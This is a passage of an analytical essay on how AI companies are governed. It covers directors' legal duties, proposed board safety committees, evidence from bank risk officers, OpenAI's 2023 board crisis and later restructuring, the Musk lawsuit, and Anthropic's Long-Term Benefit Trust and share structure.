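| The board learns that staff are skipping required tests and does nothing | Probably yes | Boeing, 2021 |
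| The board decides to skip required tests because the fine is small | Almost certainly yes | Massey |
| Staff do the required tests and the board follows the results, but a disaster happens anyway | Probably no | Boeing, 2026 |
| No law requires tests, and the board releases the model despite a warning | Probably no | Citigroup |

The law's usefulness would depend on the measures it required. If it let developers write their own safety frameworks, directors could comply by adopting a weak one. A licensing law would probably do more. In Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al* (2025), the plaintiff alleged that the drug company Teligent had no board-level system for monitoring its compliance with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, and that worsening violations bankrupted it. A drug company that cannot satisfy the FDA may have nothing to sell, so its directors have reason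 to care about compliance even if they never expect a lawsuit. The directors of an AI developer that needed a licence for each new model would be in much the same position.

Even a strong claim needs someone able to bring it. SpaceX's 3% ownership minimum rules out nearly all its shareholders. A takeover can also end a case, because people who no longer own shares usually cannot continue a derivative suit. This happened to Massey's shareholders after another coal company bought Massey. If a disaster bankrupted an AI developer, a bankruptcy trustee could pursue the directors on behalf of its creditors, who might include the victims. But the directors' insurance and personal wealth would cover very little of a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars.

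### A safety committee required by law

Legal scholars have only begun to apply these duties to AI, and some focus mainly on companies that use it. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, covers companies that replace employees with AI and expressly excludes AI developers. It notes that courts rarely enforce directors' general duty to act in the company's best interests.

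In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) study OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and propose that states amend their company law to require an AI safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. The committee would have three independent directors with expertise in AI safety, who might come from universities, AI laboratories or other companies. An association of venture capital investors could keep a list of candidates. The committee would use inside and outside experts to keep up with the risks. It would also recommend a system of safety rules to the full board, require regular audits and hold managers to the rules.

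Fan and Nguyen compare their committee to the audit, compensation and nominating committees of listed companies. The comparison is useful because an audit committee also deals with a technical subject on which managers may be tempted to hide bad news. The federal regulation they cite mainly requires companies to disclose whether they have these committees, while most of the requirements to have them come from stock exchange rules. Those rules also contain the exemption Anthropic uses for its nominations committee.

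A mandatory committee would make it hard for directors to claim they had never heard about a danger. It would also leave records that shareholders could use if the board ignored a serious warning of lawbreaking. The paper accepts that a committee would cost start-ups money, but the cost would be trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

The proposal's main weakness is that the committee would advise the board but have no stated power to stop a release. Whoever chooses the rest of the board could presumably also choose the committee's members, and replace those who objected too often. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees. Alphabet and Meta do not, but they are not start-ups. A state that imposed the rule alone might also lose companies to states that had not, as Laster warned about strict duties in general. A federal law could solve most of these problems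 by covering every developer above a certain size, letting the committee delay a model, and protecting its members from dismissal. The committee would then resemble a regulator inside the company, and the proposal would probably meet much stronger opposition.

Boeing's experience also suggests that the committee's staff matter as much as its members. Boeing's committee had independent experts and plenty of reports, but it relied on what managers told it about the factory. Three outside directors at an AI developer could not test models themselves. They would need testers who could report to them directly and whose pay did not depend on the release date.

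### Whether boards and risk officers reduce risk

Some of the best evidence on whether a board's structure affects risk comes from banks, whose collapse can hurt depositors, taxpayers and the wider economy. In *Corporate Governance of Banks and Financial Stability* (2018), Deniz Anginer and three co-authors found that, in an international sample, banks whose governance favoured shareholders took more risk, both of failing and of damaging the financial system. The effect was stronger at large banks and in countries with generous government protection for banks, where taxpayers would bear more of the losses.

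Shavell's model predicts this, since owners do not bear the whole loss when a risky strategy fails. Independent directors and easier takeovers often benefit shareholders, but at an AI developer they could increase the danger to everyone else.

Internal risk officers with real authority may instead reduce risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied about 70 of the largest American banking groups between 1995 and 2010. They scored each one on whether it had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that person was, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They measured tail risk as a bank's average share return on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with higher scores had lower tail risk. Those with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

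A company scores higher for giving its risk officer authority as well as for having one. A risk officer paid nearly as much as the chief executive can probably say no to the head of a profitable trading desk, while a junior one may only be able to object in writing. An AI developer could give its head of safety similar standing through high pay, direct access to the board and the power to delay a release.

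But the banks with strong risk officers may have been more cautious to begin with. A chief executive who dislikes risk is likely both to appoint a powerful risk officer and to avoid bad loans, so the appointment could reflect caution more than cause it. Comparing the same bank over time controls for some differences between banks, but not for a change in its leaders' attitude to risk. Anginer and his co-authors have somewhat stronger evidence of cause and effect, because they also studied what happened when a new regulation changed banks' governance.

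Ellul and Yerramilli also measured losses to the banks themselves. Their results suggest that a strong risk officer protects shareholders from disasters, which is valuable if an AI disaster would ruin the developer. The results don't show whether the same officer would hold back a profitable model to protect people outside the company. That may depend on whether the officer's job description includes protecting them.

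Pressure to meet short-term profit targets can also make a company more dangerous. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared injury records from American workplaces with stock analysts' profit forecasts for the companies that owned them. Injury rates were roughly 5–15% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies that narrowly succeeded also seem to have given employees more work and cut easily postponed spending, such as maintenance or training.

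This too is a correlation, and a busy year could raise both profits and injuries. But that doesn't easily explain why companies that beat the forecasts comfortably, and were presumably busy as well, had fewer injuries. The link was also weaker where unions were stronger and where a company's insurance premiums rose more steeply with injury claims, so managers seem to have been less willing to risk injuries when unions or insurers would hold the company to account for them.

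Now that Anthropic is a listed company, analysts forecast its results every quarter. If a new model is due shortly before a quarter ends, a few more weeks of testing could make the company miss a forecast it would otherwise have narrowly met. Outside shareholders cannot vote the founders out over one bad quarter, but a fall in the share price would reduce the wealth of founders and employees. A board that wanted to protect the safety team from this pressure could refuse to tie anyone's bonus to a release date.

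## OpenAI and directors who can overrule investors

OpenAI went much further than shielding a safety team from profit targets. From 2019 to 2025, the directors who controlled it had no duty to make money for investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people investors did not choose, who can override them to protect a company's stated purpose. In November 2023, the directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, and five days later they reinstated him.

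### A non-profit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose founders included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk. A non-profit has no shareholders, and OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. They soon concluded that donations would not pay for the research they wanted. In 2019, to take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, they moved the business and its employees into a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary. The non-profit, employees and other investors shared the rest.

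Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. The cap was loose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that, at 100 times, Microsoft could have made $1.3 trillion before reaching it. Investors also had no claim on licences for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

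The board's independence mattered more than the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI warned investors that they might lose their whole investment and would be wise to see it "in the spirit of a donation". Its duty to its mission of building safe AGI that benefits all of humanity came before any duty to make a profit. Independent directors could not own shares in the business, and investors could not vote them out. In Delaware, usually only a non-profit's own directors or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties.

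### Five days in November 2023

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman learned on a video call with fellow directors that four of the board's six members had removed him as chief executive and as a director. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the research organisation RAND; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. They had left Brockman, the board's chair, out of the decision, and he resigned in protest. Their public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

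Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement. It publicly promised to work with the new leaders but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did the investment firm Thrive Capital. OpenAI's senior managers also negotiated with the board to bring him back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of the directors' legal duties.

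On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. The board told employees that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there, and assured OpenAI's employees that they could have jobs too. On Monday about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

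The employees also had a lot of money at stake. Outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company at zero. Thrive bought shares from employees in February 2024, with Altman back in charge, at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times the $29 billion of the year before.

The board gave in on 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, three agreed to leave and D'Angelo stayed, joined by two new directors. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings but later gave it up because of antitrust concerns.

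### What is known about the directors' reasons

The public record supports a narrower account of the dismissal than the common one, in which a safety-minded board tried to stop a reckless chief executive. The board's statement concerned honesty, and its message to employees concerned the mission. Toner later said the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve that mission. According to press reports that Fried and Reiter cite, the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Altman had also reportedly clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified in 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that Altman had misled them.

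Journalists and scholars have inferred the rest, mostly from accounts of a quarrel inside the company over how fast to sell its products. Fried and Reiter say only that safety was "apparently" part of the reason, and allow that the directors may simply have disliked Altman. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* likewise presents its account as speculation.

Honesty and safety are hard to separate, though. OpenAI's directors relied on Altman for information, much as Boeing's relied on managers to tell them about the factory. A board that cannot trust what its chief executive says about a model has no good way to judge whether the model is safe to release, even if nothing has alarmed anyone yet.

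### Employees and suppliers with a share of the profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the board's defeat to how OpenAI paid for labour and computing. The company had protected its board from shareholders' votes and lawsuits. But like most start-ups, it could not afford to pay for everything in cash, so it gave employees and Microsoft a stake in its future profits. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing labour or computing that it cannot replace.

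A stake in profits changes which risks an employee wants the company to take. Suppose that releasing a model has an 80% chance of doubling a company's value and a 20% chance of bankrupting it. An engineer who receives only a salary gains little if the release succeeds and loses a job if the company goes bankrupt. A colleague who also owns $5 million of shares would see them rise to $8 million on average, and will probably favour the release.

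Microsoft's power came largely from its computers. Much of its investment reportedly consisted of cloud computing credits, and Altman had told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would in effect paralyse OpenAI. Microsoft also made the employees' threat to resign believable by offering them jobs, even though a mass resignation would probably have destroyed the value of their own shares.

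This explains well how a board with complete legal authority lost to people who had none, but not as well why 91% of the employees signed. Some were surely protecting their shares, but others may have been loyal to Altman, angry about a decision that nobody had properly explained, or afraid to be among the few who didn't sign. Employees could also use the same leverage to promote caution. If most of a developer's engineers refused to work on a model they thought dangerous, its shareholders could do little about it, although engineers who own shares are less likely to refuse.

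One remedy the chapter considers is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over three years, and fewer if it has accidents. But somebody has to measure safety, and a bonus paid after three years doesn't reflect a danger that appears after ten. Another remedy is to pay employees in cash borrowed from sympathetic lenders. The company might sell these lenders bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or bonds that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. According to the chapter, there are probably too few such lenders. The chapter concludes that citizens who believe AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements.

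### The guardians of Ben & Jerry's

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to give way to commercial pressure and so do too little. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, because investors cannot replace them and nothing rewards them for pursuing the mission well. Their phrase for the worst result is "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

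Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for supporting progressive causes. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, the two sides agreed that Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finance and operations, while an 11-member board would be responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Nine of the board's members chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them even though it owned the whole company.

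The board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for two decades. In 2008, according to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after the directors objected that the closure would devastate the local economy. If that account is right, the directors fulfilled their intended role under the deal at least once.

The public fight was about Israel. Avi Zinger, a businessman, had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream there since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in territories that Israel has occupied since 1967. In 2020 the board told managers to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. But Israeli law barred Zinger from refusing to sell in the settlements while he sold in Israel. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief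 executive added that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned that promise.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and seven US senators asked Unilever to reverse the decision. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the right to continue the sales that the directors had tried to end. He could sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, under its Hebrew and Arabic names, for as long as he wished.

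Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

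### What two failures can show

The Ben & Jerry's story is good evidence that guardians can misjudge their own power, but less clear evidence of what they cost investors. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion over a short period around the announcement. But as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and a news report they cite linked the fall to rising commodity prices. Gioino puts the loss at $20–26 billion over the following months, when even more factors could have affected the price. Jope announced his retirement in September 2022, but by then he had also failed in a bid for part of the drug company GSK.

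In their 2022 settlement, the directors also got Unilever to agree to give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups. In 2023 Unilever promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or on the farmers who grow them. The board later accused Unilever of breaking both promises.

OpenAI fits the pattern less well. Fried and Reiter argue that its directors nearly wiped out investors and may well have made the company less safe, since Altman stayed while most of the directors and the reportedly most safety-minded researchers left. The researchers they name, Murati and Sutskever, had both signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Both left to start their own AI companies, so other companies may have gained whatever OpenAI lost. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had never acted, or if it had succeeded in keeping Altman out.

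Even if both boards failed, two cases are very few. If boards like these had only a 50% chance of ending in disaster, there would still be a 25% chance that the first two both did. Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 21 years before it broke down, while OpenAI's lasted less than five. Fried and Reiter admit they have only two examples of fully protected guardians and do not claim that such guardians always fail.

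They exclude other companies controlled by foundations or trusts, such as the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Hershey's trust needs money for a school and Novo Nordisk's foundation needs it largely for medical research, so both want profits much as ordinary investors do. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves nothing similar to compare the two failures with. Ordinary boards also dismiss popular chief executives and start ruinous disputes, and a fair test would require knowing how often they do.

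Directors who bankrupted an AI company to prevent a catastrophe would have done their job. Fried and Reiter accept that an arrangement may be working as intended if guardians harm investors but advance the mission. However, they doubt that guardians at one or two companies would help society much, because competitors would take up the profitable work those companies gave up.

The two explanations of OpenAI's crisis are compatible. Its directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but not the support to make the decision last. They surprised the employees and the supplier they needed to run the company. Holding back one model for a few months would have threatened the value of employees' shares much less than losing Altman did, so the board might have been able to enforce that decision.

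### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's present structure includes such a power, though the company first planned to weaken the non-profit. In December 2024 it proposed turning the for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. The non-profit would have kept a large stake but lost control. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. But the plan needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the non-profit is incorporated, and California, where it has large operations. After talks with their offices and with civic leaders, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. The attorneys general accepted the revised plan in October.

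| | From 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on investors' profits | Up to 100 times their investment | None |
| Who controls the company's board | The non-profit's directors ran the company themselves | The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director |
| Investors' power to remove directors | None | Holders of two thirds of the other votes can remove up to a third of the board in a year, but the foundation can choose the replacements |
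| How directors must treat profit | The mission comes first | They must ignore it on safety and security, and balance it with other interests on everything else |

The foundation owns 26% of the company and will receive more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation. Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and current and former employees own the remaining 47%. The foundation can veto certain major deals and any change to the company's stated purpose.

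Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance competing interests, but OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in matters of safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair must be a foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The attorneys general required these terms, and they can in principle intervene if the foundation or the committee neglects the mission.

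A duty to consider only the mission does not always favour caution. The mission is now to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so a director who sincerely believed that a new model would save millions of lives could approve a risky release and still obey the charter. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried told Gioino that he did not think the change very important, because the attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety and security.

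The foundation has eight directors, including Altman, and all but one also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids fragmented governance, but committee members who blocked a release would often be overruling their own colleagues. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises research suggesting that foundations protect their missions better when their directors keep some distance from the company's managers. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board, although it still includes D'Angelo, who helped to dismiss Altman.

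The foundation also has a financial reason to approve releases. If a new model added $100 billion to the company's value, the foundation's shares would gain about $26 billion, and its directors could give that money to causes they favour. The directors must also consider that engineers might take a blocked project to a competitor. Partly for these reasons, Fried and Reiter think the present directors are unlikely to repeat the events of 2023. They worry more about what unknown successors might do with the same powers in twenty years.

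That prediction may comfort investors more than people who fear a catastrophe, since the directors' veto protects nobody if they are never likely to overrule the managers. OpenAI paused some training and shelved a planned model in 2026, but managers can make such decisions on their own, so neither step proves that the committee would stop a release the managers wanted.

The main outside check is therefore the two attorneys general. The law professor Roberto Tallarita, whom Fried and Reiter cite, has argued that such offices are too busy and understaffed to supervise non-profits properly. The terms may also change. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes.

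### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a former donor, has also tried to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left the board in 2018 and later founded xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, dropped the suit, and filed a similar one in August.

Musk claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use the non-profit's assets for its charitable purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them, and wanted the court to undo OpenAI's move away from its non-profit structure. OpenAI replied that he had sued too late and, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, that he had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business. Musk's past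 weakened his position as a defender of the non-profit. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), he had proposed taking control of OpenAI in early 2018, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into his car company, Tesla.

The trial in Oakland, California, included three weeks of testimony. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the deadline for suing (Michigan Public, 2026). They found that any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which International Business Times gives as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case.

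Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) points out that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury also did not need to consider Microsoft's part or Musk's hiring. The former directors testified that Altman had misled them, but the verdict did not settle whether he had.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing of his claims was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. xAI has a separate appeal against OpenAI in the same court, in a case about trade secrets.

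Such deadlines favour a company that changes gradually. A donor may have little harm to prove at the first sign of commercial ambition, and may be too late to sue once the change is unmistakable. Musk also owned a competitor that stood to gain if OpenAI lost. The attorneys general have no such conflict of interest, and to enforce the 2025 terms they would not have to prove what OpenAI's founders promised a donor ten years earlier.

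## Anthropic and the trust that appoints directors

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. OpenAI's non-profit directors had run the business themselves, whereas at Anthropic a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of the directors but leaves them to supervise the company.

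### The trust and its trustees

Shareholder lawsuits do little to make the directors of a public benefit corporation weigh the public's interests. The trust gives Anthropic's directors another reason to do so, since people with no stake in the company's profits can remove them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to be accountable for decisions whose consequences reach far beyond Anthropic.

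Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of stock, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, presents it as an experiment in which the trustees would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan of Novartis to the board, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority.

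The trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* names four in July 2026:

- Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust
- Richard Fontaine, a national security expert
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court
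- Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis

Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined the trust in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. None of the five trustees made a career in AI safety research, though Cuéllar helped lead a California working group on frontier AI.

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. OpenAI's old directors also chose their own successors, but they had much more direct power than the trustees do. The trustees can elect and remove certain directors, and they advise managers on major decisions about AI's risks. They cannot set the company's strategy, block a model or dismiss the chief executive. They also cannot tell a director how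 to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the trust.

### Who votes on what

Anthropic's 2026 prospectus divides its stock into five classes, which NDTV Profit and Financial Express describe.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on | Financial stake in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
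| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the trust's directors | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the voting weight of the founders' single Class F share adjusts so that it always makes up 50.1% of the total. If ordinary shareholders had 10 billion votes, the founders' share would have about 10.04 billion. If the company then issued another billion Class A shares, the founders' share would have about 11.04 billion. The founders can therefore issue as much stock as they like to pay for computing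 without losing control.

Each of the seven has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four can usually decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, although some decisions need more. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, have only two of the seven votes, so Dario has to persuade colleagues, whereas Musk can decide alone at SpaceX. If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes, which would let outside investors decide.

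The founders also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, counting some options and unvested stock. At the offering price these were worth about $141 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave them with about $4 billion each. They might still want a high share price to benefit the causes they support.

A founder who leaves Anthropic, or sells too many shares, can lose their place in Founder LLC. The Class F share begins to expire once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, the company takes the share back without paying for it. The Straits Times reports that founders' successors also count towards the minimum, so the control that the share gives could outlast the founders. If the company took the share back, ordinary shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust does not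 choose. Replacing those directors would take time because the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL.

### The board, seat by seat

Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked in 2026 whether the trust really elected a majority of the board, and answered "Kinda". The Straits Times and The Tech Portal report that the trust elects four of the seven directors.

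| Seat | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| 1. Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board | Founder LLC and ordinary shareholders |
| 2. Dario Amodei, chief executive | Founder LLC and ordinary shareholders |
| 3. Unnamed in the September version of the filing | Founder LLC and ordinary shareholders |
| 4, 5 and 6 | The trust alone |
| 7 | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

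The reports probably describe the same four seats. In the filing, Anthropic said the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" its directors, which allows for an exception. The Associated Press account is the most specific, so the safest reading is that the trust fully controls three seats and shares control of a fourth.

The Associated Press expects the founders to control the nominating committee. They can do so partly because the trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, which allows Daniela Amodei to sit on the committee.

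Suppose Anthropic's testers warn that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the trustees want a delay but the managers do not. The trustees can advise the managers to wait. If that fails, they can try to persuade the board, which can order a delay with four votes. If the three directors the founders elected all side with management, all four of the trust's choices must vote for it. The trust can replace directors four, five and six if they refuse, but it needs the committee's consent to replace the seventh.

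The founders also need the seventh director to form a majority. That director therefore resembles an arbitrator whom both sides had to accept, and would decide a serious dispute between them. The same four votes could dismiss Amodei as chief executive, even if Founder LLC objected.

A vacancy in the seventh seat would probably favour the managers. The board could then split three to three, and a proposal to delay the model would ordinarily fail on a tie. The release would go ahead because officers decide on releases unless the board stops them. The committee could therefore help the managers win by rejecting every candidate the trust put forward, without choosing a director itself. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

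### Whether shareholders can end the trust

The trust's designers also gave shareholders a way to abolish it or change its powers. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". Using it requires a supermajority, well above half of the votes. The designers expected the required proportion to rise as the trust gained power and the company gained experience with it.

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives a threshold for September 2023 to November 2025 of 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own stock and some non-voting shares. A second route depended on majorities among the founders' shares and among investors' preferred shares.

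Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's largely because of this provision, according to Gioino's article in Fortune (2026). But the article appeared in June 2026, before Anthropic published its new share structure.

It is not publicly clear whether the kill switch survived the listing in its old form. Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment but does not specify them. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the possible end of that stock, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". There is therefore probably still some way to end the trust's power, but these reports do not establish that shareholders can use it on their own. It is also unclear whether the founders' 50.1% would count in such a vote.

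The answer to the second question determines who has the final say. Suppose the threshold is still 75%.

| | Founder LLC's votes count | Only ordinary shares count |
|---|---|---|
| Could outside investors end the trust against the founders' wishes? | No, they have at most 49.9% | Probably, with 75% of the ordinary votes |
| Could the founders end it? | Yes, with about half of the ordinary votes | Only with 75% of the ordinary votes |

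If the founders' votes count, the kill switch gives investors little protection. It would let the founders threaten trustees who tried to overrule them, as long as about half of the ordinary shareholders agreed. If only ordinary shares count, the trustees need to keep just over a quarter of those votes. The founders hold roughly an eighth of the company's shares, which could supply a good part of that quarter.

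A higher threshold would make the trust safer in both cases. At 85%, the founders would need about 70% of the ordinary votes even if Founder LLC's share counted.

A shareholder vote also takes time. Listed companies usually give shareholders weeks to consider a proposal, and under Delaware law the board normally has to propose a change to the charter before shareholders can vote on it. Trustees with the support of four directors might therefore delay a dangerous model before anyone could abolish the trust. They would find it harder to hold back profitable models year after year. Even without the trust, Anthropic's directors would have to balance profit against the public benefit in the charter.

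### Trustees with nothing to gain from a release

The best argument for the trust is that its members gain nothing when a risky model makes the company more valuable, whereas OpenAI's foundation benefits. The trustees are also separate from the directors they appoint, while most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company board they appoint.

Anthropic has also warned investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its mission. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports a further warning that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. Someone who bought shares after reading this has little ground to complain if the board holds back a model. The warnings did not deter buyers, who paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic first suggested. Investors may have accepted the risk to their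 profits, or they may have doubted that the trust would ever cost them much.

There is reason for doubt, because the trust is not publicly known to have used its power against management. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The trust did not stop this, although its appointees did not yet have a majority on the board. The trustees may have agreed with that decision, or they may have changed others in private. A power to remove directors can also work without being used, if managers avoid proposals they expect the trustees to oppose. Outsiders cannot easily tell such a trust from one that never objects.

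Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised Anthropic for not publishing the trust's details and not showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The prospectus disclosed much of the missing detail, but only a real dispute with stockholders could show whether the trust can act against their wishes.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She also doubted that people immersed in Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about what "public benefit" means. As at OpenAI, a director could sincerely cite the mission as a reason to release a powerful model or to hold it back. If the trustees share the managers' view of what benefits humanity, their independence from profit will not make them more cautious.

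The trustees also have other careers, and they probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them what its tests have found, much as Boeing's safety committee depended on managers. The board's safety and risk committee could help, since Narasimhan has long experience of a heavily regulated industry. But OpenAI's committee can halt a release, and Anthropic has not publicly given its committee that power. The trust could use its power better if it had its own technical staff and a right to see test results before a release.

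### What the November 2026 listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold about 980 million shares, roughly 7% of the total, to the public for $81.3 billion. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion worth of shares in a private sale.

The new public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, but over time they may affect whether shareholders use their power to end the trust. Most earlier shareholders have agreed not to sell some or all of their shares for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and other large holders have agreed to the same for up to a year. As these limits end during 2027, people who invested in a private company with an unusual mission can sell to funds that care only about returns. If only ordinary shares count towards ending the trust, its survival may depend on these buyers.

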